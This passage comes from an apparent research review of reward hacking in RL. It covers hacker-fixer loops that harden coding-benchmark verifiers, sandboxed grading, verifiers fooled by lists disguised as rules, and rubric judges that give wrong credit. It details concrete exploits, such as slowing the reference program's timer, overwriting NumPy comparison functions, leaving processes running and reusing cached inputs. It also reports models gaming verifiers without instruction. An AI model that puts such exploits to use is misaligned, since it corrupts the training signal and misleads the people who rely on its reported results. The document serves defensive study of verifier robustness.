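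A single validation attempt is also good at catching a patch that breaks the task outright, but much worse at catching a gradual narrowing of what counts as a solution. A patch that rejects 2% of honest solutions will nearly always pass validation by a competent solver. After ten such patches, each rejecting a further 2% of the honest solutions still accepted, the verifier would accept only 82% of the original honest solutions (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

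### Why the hacker may read the verifier

In practice, the attacker that matters is a policy in training, which usually sees the task and its working environment but not the verifier's source. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless let their hacker read the source because they wanted a weak model to produce defences that would hold against a stronger one. With access to the source, a weaker model can look for what the checks omit instead of guessing. The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the team planned to test the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

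One task in KernelBench, the graphics-program benchmark, shows the advantage. Its verifier calculates the speedup as

speedup = running time of the reference program / running time of the submission

The verifier did not check that the reference program was still running at its normal speed, so slowing down the reference raised the score just as speeding up the submission did. One such attack earned a reported speedup of 93,862 times. A blind attacker could have worked out the idea from the formula, but none did in 49 blind attempts on that task, while verifier-aware hackers used it twice.

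Reading the source could also lead the hacker to exploits that an attacker without it would never find, which would waste rounds. The team therefore instructs the hacker to ignore any exploit it would have almost no chance of finding without the source, such as one that depends on the name of an internal variable. The team also recommends withdrawing access to the source after the eighth of the ten rounds, so that the last two test the verifier under realistic conditions.

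### How repairs spread between tasks

All 100 tasks in the first level of KernelBench use the same verifier code, so the unchecked clock described earlier was a flaw in every one of them. 100 fixers working separately would each have had to repair it. The team instead gave the fixers a shared defence pool, to which each fixer adds any repair that is not specific to its own task.

When new repairs appear in the pool, a task uses its next round to adopt them instead of running an attack, and it must still pass validation afterwards. A task can do this only once before it must run its own attack. Otherwise, it could keep importing repairs without anyone looking for its particular weaknesses. The tasks wait for one another at the end of each round so they all start the next one with the same pool.

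During the KernelBench run, the pool collected 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final verifier for task 001, which asks for a faster matrix multiplication, contained defences from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Some of these defences ran the reference program and the submission in separate processes. Another replaced predictable random seeds, which had let a submission anticipate the test inputs.

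Sharing helps only where tasks have verifier code in common. It would not have helped much with the virtual-display task, whose weaknesses came from its own check for a display.

### Results on KernelBench

Zhong and colleagues hardened the KernelBench tasks for about 24 hours and then tested the verifier for task 001. They reported attack success rates, the share of deliberate attempts to cheat that earn the reward, for hinted and unhinted attacks. In a hinted attack, the attacker receives a description of a known exploit and must make it work. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried each of 15 publicly reported exploits nine times. Some of these exploits were found by people and others by models from several developers. Dropping a few attempts that produced no program left 133 hinted attacks. The team also collected 49 unhinted attacks from each attacking model. An attack succeeded if the verifier reported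 a speedup of at least 12 times.

The same models also attempted the task honestly so that the team could measure the benign solve rate, which is the share of honest attempts that the verifier accepts. The team collected all the submissions once and graded them with successive versions of the verifier, so differences in results between versions come from the verifier alone.

| Verifier | Gemini hinted (%) | Gemini unhinted (%) | Gemini benign (%) | Claude hinted (%) | Claude unhinted (%) | Claude benign (%) |
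|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 76 | 98 | 44 | 61 | 90 |
| Round 2 | 17 | 2 | 98 | 11 | 2 | 90 |
| Round 5 | 41 | 61 | 98 | 15 | 2 | 92 |
| Round 8 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Final | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 92 |

From round 8 onwards no attack succeeded, and the honest solutions passed as often as before. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is particularly encouraging because a Gemini hacker shaped these defences, so they might have worked only against attacks typical of Gemini models.

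These are the figures after the team relaxed two defences that had blocked honest solutions. That change probably also caused the reversal at round 5, where Gemini's success rates rose back to 41% and 61%. Before the change, the round 5 verifier accepted only 5% of Gemini's hinted attacks and none of its unhinted ones, but it also accepted no honest solutions. The two over-strict defences had apparently been blocking most of Gemini's attacks, and relaxing them let those attacks through again. By round 8, the verifier had other defences that blocked them. If a verifier also rejects honest solutions, the attack success rate against it therefore doesn't predict how well it will resist attacks once that problem is fixed. A later round also doesn't always produce a better verifier than an earlier one.

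The team then repeated the hardening without verifier access, without the shared pool, and without either.

| Hacker and pool | Gemini hinted (%) | Gemini unhinted (%) | Claude hinted (%) | Claude unhinted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, no pool | 52 | 20 | 44 | 61 |
| Blind, with pool | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Verifier-aware, no pool | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier-aware, with pool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

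Either addition alone gives most of the benefit. In the first row, with a blind hacker and no pool, the hacker ran out of ideas and the process marked the task robust at round 2. Yet Claude's attacks succeeded exactly as often against that verifier as against the original.

Even if 49 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. At a rate of just 1%, a policy that used such attacks in every rollout would be rewarded for about five of them per step in a run with 512 outputs per step. A policy that seldom tries to cheat would produce fewer successful attacks, but the growth law applies even when starting from only a few.

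The hacker was still finding new exploits when the full run ended after 14 rounds, including those spent adopting shared repairs. The outside attackers had been failing since round 8, so their failure reflects the limits of what blind attackers could find rather than an absence of flaws.

The outside attackers also never learned whether an attempt had passed, which put them at a disadvantage compared with a policy in training. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that grading old submissions with a new verifier is a fair test only when attackers get no such feedback. A policy cannot read the verifier either, but each update depends on the verifier's rewards, and over a long run those rewards carry a good deal of information about what the verifier accepts.

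### Weaker results on Terminal Bench

KernelBench is a favourable case because a hundred tasks contribute repairs to what is essentially one verifier. Zhong and colleagues also hardened 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which differ in subject and in what their verifiers check. For these tasks, Gemini 3 Flash acted as the solver as well as the hacker and fixer, so the team tested each patch against an actual attempt at the task. On KernelBench, they had used the fixed reference solution to save effort.

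Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted attacks succeeded 39% of the time before hardening and 17% afterwards. The share of tasks it passed at least once in three attempts fell from 56% to 30%. In some of these passes, the model had ignored its instructions and solved the task honestly. When the team excluded passes that a judge model considered honest, the drop was proportionally similar, from 31.5% to 12.7%.

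The original verifiers were more vulnerable than the audit had indicated. The audit found exploits in 28 of the 77 tasks. In the new tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the audit's three attackers, hacked about 36 of the 77 at least once, even after the judge's filtering. Differences between the two judging procedures may explain some of the gap. Still, an audit's count is best read as a minimum, because it depends on how many attempts the attackers made.

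Hinted attacks were harder to stop, and their success rate fell only from 50% to 39% after hardening. The team used eight exploits proposed in public discussions. All eight depended on the verifier running in the environment where the agent had just been working, without checking that the programs it used were still genuine. The most successful exploit relied on the verifier not checking whether processes started by the agent were still running, and its success rate fell from 87% to 73%. Success rates fell for all eight exploits. The overall fall is statistically significant, but the individual falls are not after correction for testing eight at once.

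The hardened verifiers also rejected some honest work. The benign solve rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, a loss of about a seventh of the solutions that the original verifiers had accepted. In one task, which involved debugging a logistic regression program, the fixer responded to a faked sign of success by adding a check that compared the program's gradients with those of a reference version. The check blocked the fake, but it also rejected honest solutions that had added regularisation, a standard way of discouraging extreme parameter values, because regularisation changes the gradients. In training, false negatives like these would penalise good work.

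The variations on the method suggest that stronger defences did worse on honest solutions. The original rates below combine the tests from three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Verifier | Hinted attacks (%) | Unhinted attacks (%) | Benign solve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.6 | 42.3 | 79.2 |
| Blind hacker, with pool | 56.2 | 22.3 | 77.0 |
| Verifier-aware hacker, no pool | 45.9 | 24.0 | 72.6 |
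| Verifier-aware hacker, with pool | 39.5 | 16.9 | 64.8 |

The full method gave the best protection but the lowest benign solve rate. With a blind hacker, successful unhinted attacks fell by almost half and honest solutions passed nearly as often as before, but hinted attacks succeeded more often. After the judge's filtering, their success rate rose from 42.9% to 50.7%, which is unlikely to be chance. The team attributes this to the blind hacker never trying exploits of the hinted kind, so the fixer never defended against them. The fixer's other repairs also added new scripts to the verifier, which the hinted exploits could interfere with too.

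### Hardening by design

The hinted attacks on Terminal Bench show a problem with repairing a verifier one exploit at a time. A check for tampering has limited use in an environment the agent has controlled, because the agent may have altered the tools the check relies on. Designers can avoid this by grading the work in an environment the agent has never had access to. The October version of the hacker-fixer loop makes this change before its first round, and it stopped most of the hinted attacks.

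*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 jobs in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. The verifiers have to run that code, and their designers treated it as potentially hostile from the start.

After each job, a verifier in a separate container copies the agent's workspace and rebuilds the program from source. It ignores any program the agent already built, so it tests the code the agent submitted. The rebuilt program runs as a user with few permissions, who cannot write to the reward file or read the expected outputs. The verifier also shuts down the agent's processes before it calculates the reward. If the build fails, fewer tests run than expected, or grading takes too long, the reward is zero, so an agent gains nothing by preventing a test from running.

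These measures deal with tampering and leaked answers, and also with exploits nobody has thought of yet, as long as those exploits need access the agent doesn't have. They don't help when a check covers too little, so Zeng, Liu and Lin also had to consider what each test would accept. On tasks that reward speed, the verifier generates its inputs at grading time and uses different ones to test correctness and speed, so a program cannot store its answers during the first test and reuse them in the second. The tests for an interpreter of the programming language Lua include programs that should stop with an error, because an interpreter that ignored errors would otherwise pass. Each new job also includes tests that the code from the previous job fails, so leaving the code unchanged gets no reward.

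Even so, the designers still needed adversarial rounds. They attacked their own verifiers during development, and several early versions failed.

| Task | What the early verifier failed to check | Result of the attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| File server | That only the grader had written the reward | Passed | The score travels by a route that the agent cannot write to |
| Go toolchain | That the submitted program had not read the expected outputs | 62 of 133 test cases passed | The program runs without permission to read them |
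| Rails web application | That warnings about outdated code were switched on | Passed the warnings check | The verifier captures warnings inside the running program |
| BoringSSL, a cryptography library | That the program repeated its calculation when an input recurred | Speedup of 194 times, against 38 for the reference solution | The input changes on every timed call |

The first two repairs now look like part of the original design, so some of that design apparently came from attack and repair. This makes the contrast with the hacker-fixer loop less sharp. The loop's KernelBench fixers arrived at similar defences, separating processes and making test inputs unpredictable.

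The two approaches need different resources. Zeng, Liu and Lin relied on people who understood each task, and engineers with at least five years of experience reviewed every task in two rounds. Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on model use for all their hardening runs, variations and tests, which is low enough that the process can be repeated whenever a stronger hacker becomes available. Expensive human effort is probably best used on the boundaries between the agent and the grader, because one good boundary blocks many exploits at once. Automated rounds are better suited to the checks inside those boundaries, which differ from task to task and tend to have several independent flaws.

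The effectiveness of the two approaches is harder to compare. The *Multi-step SWE* examples show attacks that the finished verifiers block, but the designers wrote each new check in response to the attack it blocks. The June loop faced attackers that had played no part in building its defences, which is a more demanding test. *Multi-step SWE* also tested each new check against the reference solutions, but a check can accept those and still reject honest work that solves the task differently.

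## What still gets through a hardened verifier?

By October 2026, the hacker-fixer loop could stop most attacks by models that couldn't read the verifier, but it stopped fewer than half of the attacks by the strongest model that could read it. Zeng and colleagues hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks and tested them against Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that did the hardening. Hardening cut Opus 5's success rate from 69.9% to 12.1% when it saw only the task, and from 99.3% to 63.1% when it could also read the verifier's source.

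We can't predict RL behavior directly from either figure, because a policy in training usually can't read the source code but does learn from its rewards.

### A separate sandbox and three gates

The October method first moves grading to a fresh sandbox. To decide which files to copy there, it runs the reference solution in a disposable copy of the environment and compares the files before and after to list those a solution produces. When an agent finishes a task, the system copies only the listed files into the sandbox for the verifier to grade, leaving behind any altered tools and background processes.

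The first version of this output list is deliberately broad, usually covering the whole working directory, because omitting a necessary file would make legitimate solutions fail. The fixer can shorten the list later. When Zeng and colleagues froze the list, verifier-aware attacks by Opus 5 still succeeded 86.6% of the time after hardening.

The adversarial rounds then run much as they did in June. Two weaker OpenAI models serve as hackers and fixers, GPT-5.6-Luna on Terminal Bench and SETA and GPT-5.6-Terra on KernelBench. The hacker can now read the verifier in every round, and a judge model confirms that a rewarded attempt was a hack before the fixer acts on it. Each repair must also pass three gates.

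1. **Patch review.** A model compares the old and new versions. It rejects the repair if it weakens a check, hides the tests or changes what counts as completing the task.
2. **Replay.** The system reruns a stored collection of honest solutions, all of which must pass.
3. **Fresh solve.** A solver attempts the task without seeing the verifier or the reference solution. If it passes, the system adds its solution to the collection, provided that it can be replayed.

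If a repair fails, the fixer receives the reason and can try again in the same round.

The gates protected honest work well. With them, the benign solve rate of Opus 5 fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%, compared with a fall to 71.2% without them. Removing replay alone lowered the rate by 3.6 percentage points, while removing either of the other two gates alone caused no measurable drop. The gates seem to overlap a good deal on average, although the fresh solver caught one harmful repair that 11 replayed solutions had missed.

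### What fifteen rounds achieved

Zeng and colleagues tested the Terminal Bench verifiers at several points during hardening. Opus 5 made three attempts per task under each condition, or 306 in all. An attack counted as successful only if it earned full reward and GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger OpenAI model, judged it to be a hack. Both the unhinted and hinted attackers were blind.

| State of the verifiers | Benign solve rate (%) | Unhinted attacks (%) | Hinted attacks (%) | Verifier-aware attacks (%) |
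|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate sandbox, no rounds | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Round 2 | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| Round 5 | 91.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| Round 10 | 91.5 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 |
| Round 15 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

The sandbox provided most of the protection against blind attackers. The hints described the same eight exploits as in June, all of which relied on the verifier running where the agent had worked. Once grading moved elsewhere, the hints were out of date, and attackers with hints did worse than attackers without them. The final 5.2% is good evidence that those eight exploits rarely work now, but it doesn't show how well the verifiers would resist a well-informed attacker. When the team ran the rounds without the sandbox, attackers with hints still succeeded 82.0% of the time.

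The sandbox alone helped very little against attackers that could read the source. Nearly all of the improvement against them came from the rounds. The verifier-aware success rate fell by almost 10 points a round over the first two rounds, but by only about 0.8 points a round over the last five. Part of this slowdown is built in, because the loop stops working on a task when its hacker runs out of successful attacks.

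After round 5, the unhinted success rate fell only from 13.1% to 12.1%, a difference of three attempts out of 306. A team that tested only with blind attackers might reasonably have stopped hardening the verifier then, even though later rounds were still closing exploits that a verifier-aware attacker could use.

The remaining unhinted successes were also concentrated in a few tasks. With three attempts per task, Opus 5 hacked only 18 tasks (17.6%) at least once, and it succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on those. If every task had the same 12.1% success rate, it would have hacked about 32% of them at least once. This concentration matters for training because GRPO compares rollouts on the same task. A policy that attacked as Opus 5 did would fail to hack most tasks but could earn frequent rewards for cheating on those 18.

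### KernelBench and SETA

The gap between blind and verifier-aware attackers is widest on KernelBench. Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 KernelBench tasks and 155 SETA tasks, and tested both sets with three stronger models.

| Benchmark | Attacker | Unhinted, before (%) | Unhinted, after (%) | Verifier-aware, before (%) | Verifier-aware, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 | 7.8 | 82.4 | 49.3 |
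| Terminal Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 99.3 | 63.1 |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 8.2 | 83.3 | 40.2 |
| KernelBench | GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 62.9 |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 81.1 |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| SETA | GPT-5.6-Sol | 69.0 | 20.2 | 80.6 | 66.2 |
| SETA | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1 | 35.1 | 98.9 | 74.2 |
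| SETA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 | 27.5 | 92.9 | 71.8 |

On KernelBench, none of the final unhinted attacks by GPT-5.6-Sol or Opus 5 succeeded. With the source, however, each model hacked about 90% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Many exploits therefore remained, and the 0% reflects how hard they were to find without the source. The June tests on KernelBench used only blind attackers, so they could not have revealed such a gap.

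Hardening was least effective on SETA, whose automatically generated tasks cover many kinds of software. Blind attacks by Opus 5 still succeeded about a third of the time, and Gemini's benign solve rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

One SETA task is to repair a program so that it shuts down its worker processes properly, forcibly stopping any that do not respond. The original verifier read the shutdown messages in a log but did not check that the workers had stopped. The fixer added that check, but the verifier still did not confirm that the processes it was watching were the original workers. After four repairs to the verifier in total, Luna's hacker failed three times, and so did Opus 5 with access to the source.

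### Each repair became the next target

On the Terminal Bench tasks, Zeng and colleagues tried repairing each verifier once against many attacks instead of over repeated rounds. For each task, they allowed up to 45 attacks on the verifier in its new sandbox, kept up to 15 successful ones, and gave them all to the fixer together. With the three gates in place, verifier-aware attacks by Opus 5 then succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% after repeated rounds. Without the gates, the single repair brought the rate down to 72.5%, but the benign solve rate fell to 83.0%.

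The comparison isn't quite fair, because the repeated rounds cost about $153 in model use and the single repairs about $25, a difference Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. But the loop was already ahead after two rounds, when its verifier-aware success rate was 76.8% and its hacker had made at most six attempts per task. The single repairs drew on a larger bank of attacks, but that evidently didn't make up for never attacking the repaired version.

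The Astropy task shows that a single repair can leave a verifier exploitable. After the move to a separate sandbox, the agent's test files could still replace the genuine ones. The fixer then allowed only the file with the corrected code into the sandbox and gave the verifier its own tests.

The verifier still had to run the submitted file, and the next attack exploited this. The tests compared results using a function from NumPy, a standard numerical library, and the verifier did not check whether the submitted code had overwritten that function. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, but the verifier did not check whether that had been overwritten either. The fixer then put the comparisons directly into the tests.

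Later attacks no longer targeted the comparisons. The hacker could supply prepared answers, skip tests or end the program early, because the verifier did not confirm that the answers came from a real calculation or that every test had finished. Further repairs made the verifier check correctness independently and require every test to finish.

The single repair also gave the verifier its own tests, but it kept the vulnerable NumPy comparison function. Opus 5 beat that version in all three verifier-aware attempts and failed in all three against the version from the repeated rounds. Attackers had no need to exploit the comparison while they could still replace the tests, which was easier, so attacks on the earlier version gave the fixer little reason to deal with it.

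*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with leaked answers. Luo, Luu and colleagues found that a patch can block a recorded exploit but leave the same protected information available by another route. Replaying the old exploit would then make the repair look successful, so they run new attempts after each repair and review any that pass.

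Repeated rounds of repair can also miss an exploit. On a KernelBench task about calculating averages, the loop made five repairs and labelled the verifier robust. Opus 5 then found that the verifier timed only the work done on the graphics processor, so a submission could do the calculation on the main processor and be credited with an enormous speedup.

Other gaps can't be closed by changing the verifier. Zhong and colleagues mention a Terminal Bench task in which the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so a verifier that checks only the final state can't detect whether the agent overwrote the file first.

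### Can weaker models protect verifiers from stronger ones?

Zeng and colleagues present their results as "weak-to-strong" hardening, in which today's models harden verifiers against more capable ones. The basic finding is solid, since both blind and verifier-aware attacks succeeded less often on all three benchmarks and for all three stronger attackers. By the team's incomplete estimates, the process costs an average of $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, so a lab could afford to repeat it often.

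However, the weaker model's search produced only part of the improvement. The new sandbox, which required no hacker to set up, accounts for about 40 of the 58 percentage points of improvement against unhinted attacks by Opus 5. The search helped most clearly against verifier-aware attackers, and that benefit depended on the hacker's own access to the source. When the team removed that access, Opus 5's final success rate was 91.2% for verifier-aware attacks and 25.8% for unhinted ones. The weaker model seems to have made up for its lack of ability with better information, an advantage that disappears if the stronger attacker has the same information.

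A more capable blind attacker might also work out more of what a verifier checks from the task alone, and so find more exploits. Opus 5 can already carry out many exploits that it can't find without help, hence the gap between 12.1% and 63.1%. The experiments compare only today's weaker and stronger models, and there is no obvious way to extrapolate from the gap between them to a much larger one.

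The 102 Terminal Bench tasks are ones that Luna could both solve and hack. This makes sense for an experiment, because a solver has to confirm that each repaired task is still possible. But labs will want to train stronger models on tasks that weaker ones can't solve, where the fresh-solve gate wouldn't help. Those are also the tasks on which a rare exploit gets the most weight under GRPO.

### What a measured 0% means

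Suppose each attack has an independent probability *p* of success. The probability that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the 49 failed attacks against the June version of KernelBench, the bound is 5.9%. If an attacker could beat the verifier once in every 17 attempts on average, there would still be a 5% chance that all 49 attacks would fail.

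For individual tasks in the October tests, the bound is much weaker. Opus 5 initially hacked 295 tasks across the three benchmarks without hints, and after hardening it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. Three failures give an upper bound of 63% on the hack rate for each task. The true rates may be far lower, and the results for all the tasks together are much more informative, but three failures are weak evidence that any particular verifier is safe, including the one for Astropy.

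Even a far lower exploit rate can matter in training. If a policy tries to cheat in 1% of its rollouts and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, 1 rollout in 10,000 earns reward through an exploit. A run of 1,000 steps with 512 rollouts per step would then include about 51 rewarded exploits among its 512,000 rollouts. A test of 49 attacks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, would have no successes more than 99% of the time. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 consecutive failures.

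The figure of 51 assumes that the exploit rate stays constant, but training can raise or lower it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 RL runs, with more than 19.3 million rollouts, on coding tasks with two known loopholes. It measured how long each run took to reach a step in which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point, while others that hardly hacked at first found the exploit and quickly came to use it more. The timing also depended on the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts per task and the learning rate, and it varied between runs with identical settings. Even an exact measurement of hacking before training would therefore predict later hacking poorly.

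### Which attacker resembles a policy in training?

Several differences separate the test attackers from a policy.

| Attacker | Reads the verifier | Gets reward feedback between attempts | Attempts per task | Told to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind attacker in the tests | No | No | 3 | Yes |
| Verifier-aware attacker in the tests | Yes | No | 3 | Yes |
| Policy in training | Usually not | Yes, through updates | Thousands | No |

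The last row assumes a run of 512,000 rollouts spread evenly over 102 tasks, which gives about 5,000 attempts at each.

Zhong and colleagues treat the blind attacker as the realistic threat, but a policy can learn from its rewards some of what it would learn from reading the verifier's source code. In the experiments with decimal sums, for example, a model learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected English, although it never saw that rule.

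Results from the verifier-aware attacker, by contrast, may overstate the danger. Some of its exploits could depend on internal details that a policy would be very unlikely to discover by trial and error. It is also told to cheat, which changes behaviour considerably. When Luo and colleagues reviewed Terminal Bench 2.1 transcripts from models with no such instructions, they confirmed hacks by Opus 5 on 4.48% of the passed tasks they compared, and by GPT-5.6-Sol on 12.82%. In the October tests, where both models were told to cheat, Opus 5 was the more successful attacker. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can be better at hacking than another and still be less inclined to do it.

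Zhong and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that if the hacker and the policy come from the same generation of models, they have had similar training and will probably think of similar exploits, so the hacker should find most of what the policy would find. This is plausible at the start of RL but becomes less so as rewards change the policy. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes the general point that training pushes a policy towards the inputs that a verifier scores wrongly. A correction made before a round of training may therefore stop working after it.

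Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues trained a policy against their hardened verifiers. The October team leaves this for future work.

The closest available evidence comes from Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They used their repair system on 256 coding tasks with eight kinds of deliberate flaws, then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO for 40,960 rollouts. Before this training, they fine-tuned the model on data that included 3,000 examples of hacking, so it began with some idea of how to cheat.

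In one run, they used the policy from before RL to look for exploits and repaired each task separately. This fixed only 9 of the 256 tasks. Hacks then made up 37.19% of rollouts during training, compared with 36.90% when they repaired nothing. This is evidence against the idea that a similar model will anticipate the exploits a policy learns, because even the same model missed most of them before training. But this search was much less thorough than the hacker-fixer loop, which tells its hacker to cheat and attacks each new version.

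In another run, Lu and colleagues copied the early repairs to tasks with a similar structure, which secured 192 of the 256 tasks. Hacks fell to 19, or 0.05% of rollouts. The other 64 tasks were still exploitable but accounted for only 14 of those hacks. The team argues that hacking normally spreads from one kind of task to another, and that the repaired tasks no longer rewarded it enough for it to take hold. If so, verifiers might not all need to be perfect to keep hacking rare. But this was a single run of 160 steps with a small model, and a longer one might have given the remaining exploits time to spread.

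In a third experiment, Lu and colleagues closed the obvious openings. They prepared 32 tasks with isolated grading, protected tests and no leaked answers, but gave each verifier only two or three test cases. Over 60 training steps, an average of 22.3% of rollouts passed the verifier with wrong code. Some of these may have been honest mistakes, since the team counted any wrong solution that passed. Isolation could not have stopped the wrong code from passing, because it was in the files the verifier was supposed to grade.

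## How can a verifier be gamed when its code has no bug?

More test cases would have caught much of that wrong code, but adding tests only helps if they measure what the designers want. A verifier can run exactly as intended and still reward the wrong thing, because it checks an observable property that usually accompanies the one the designers care about. A policy that produces only the checked property earns full reward, and the code has no bug to fix.

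### Listing the cases instead of stating the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* using logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, including features such as colour, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The model is instructed to give a rule that captures the pattern in the trains' features.

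The verifier tests an answer on the trains in the puzzle, because a correct rule can be written in many ways and might not match a stored solution. It accepts any answer that picks out every eastbound train and no westbound one. The code does this correctly, but an answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, even though it contains no rule and can't classify a new train.

Some models gave that kind of list. Others wrote what looked like a rule, saying that a train was eastbound if it had any of several cars identified by name. Helff and colleagues find these disguised lists more worrying and suggest that training may push models to conceal their shortcuts. The answers alone aren't enough to establish this, since a model might phrase a list as a rule just because the instructions asked for a rule.

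To tell lists from rules, the team renames every train and car but leaves the features and labels unchanged. Train 0 might become t1, but it still has a red car and is still eastbound. A rule about red cars still works on the renamed puzzle, but a list of the old names fails because no train has them any more. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test needs only the final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

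### Which models took the shortcut?

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The last two columns below cover only the hardest level, and "solved" means the answer also passed on the renamed puzzle.

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles | Hardest level, solved (%) | Hardest level, shortcuts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44 | 23.6 |
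| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3 | 73.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2 | 2.8 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 to 14 | 0 |

On the hardest puzzles, the original verifier would have accepted about 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers, but only 3% were rules that still held after renaming.

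The team describes the shortcut as specific to models trained with RLVR, and none of the other models took it. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR never took it either, and GPT-5 nano accounts for almost three quarters of all the cases. The team also had to presume which OpenAI models had been trained with RLVR. The comparison between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B is more informative, because the later model had the same kind of training for longer. OLMo-3.1 32B took the shortcut 13 times and OLMo-3 32B never did. The number is small, but the increase is in the expected direction.

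More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the two harder levels. This fits the growth law, under which an exploit gains most on tasks where honest attempts usually fail. Shortcuts and genuine solutions became more common as GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort increased, so extra reasoning seems to have helped the model find both.

### What happens when the renamed puzzle sets the reward?

To test whether the verifier causes the shortcut, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each. One run used the original verifier, and the other rewarded an answer only if it worked on a renamed puzzle. They tracked both scores, each out of 10, in both runs.

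With the original verifier, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The score on the original puzzles then kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed close to zero.

This repair is unusually clean because it can't cause the verifier to reject a rule that refers only to features. Such a rule gives the same labels whatever the trains are called. But the repaired verifier still checks only the labels, so an answer that listed each eastbound train's full combination of features would still pass after renaming, even though it isn't a general rule. The experiment compared single runs on one kind of puzzle, so we can't tell whether longer training would lead a policy to give that answer.

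### Weak judges and strong judges

The trains have an exact rule to find, but many questions in medicine and science have no single right answer. For these, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a particular question. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. In the datasets that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used, every weight is positive, and the reward is

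*R* = (sum of *w_k* *g_k*) / (sum of *w_k*)

where *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g_k* is 1 if the judge credits the answer with meeting it and 0 otherwise.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained with GRPO on medical and science questions. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore came from how they applied the rubric.

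Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training (%) | New credits that the panel rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 39, rising to 65 |
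| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria by the panel's standard. By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the new credits were wrong. As with the decimal sums, a modest error rate at the start was a poor predictor of what the policy would learn. The share of wrong credits rose by a similar amount when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14B and 32B policies, so the problem wasn't limited to a very small model.

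The medical runs also had an outside check, HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, which undid about a fifth of the gain but still left the model better than it started. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316 by step 450.

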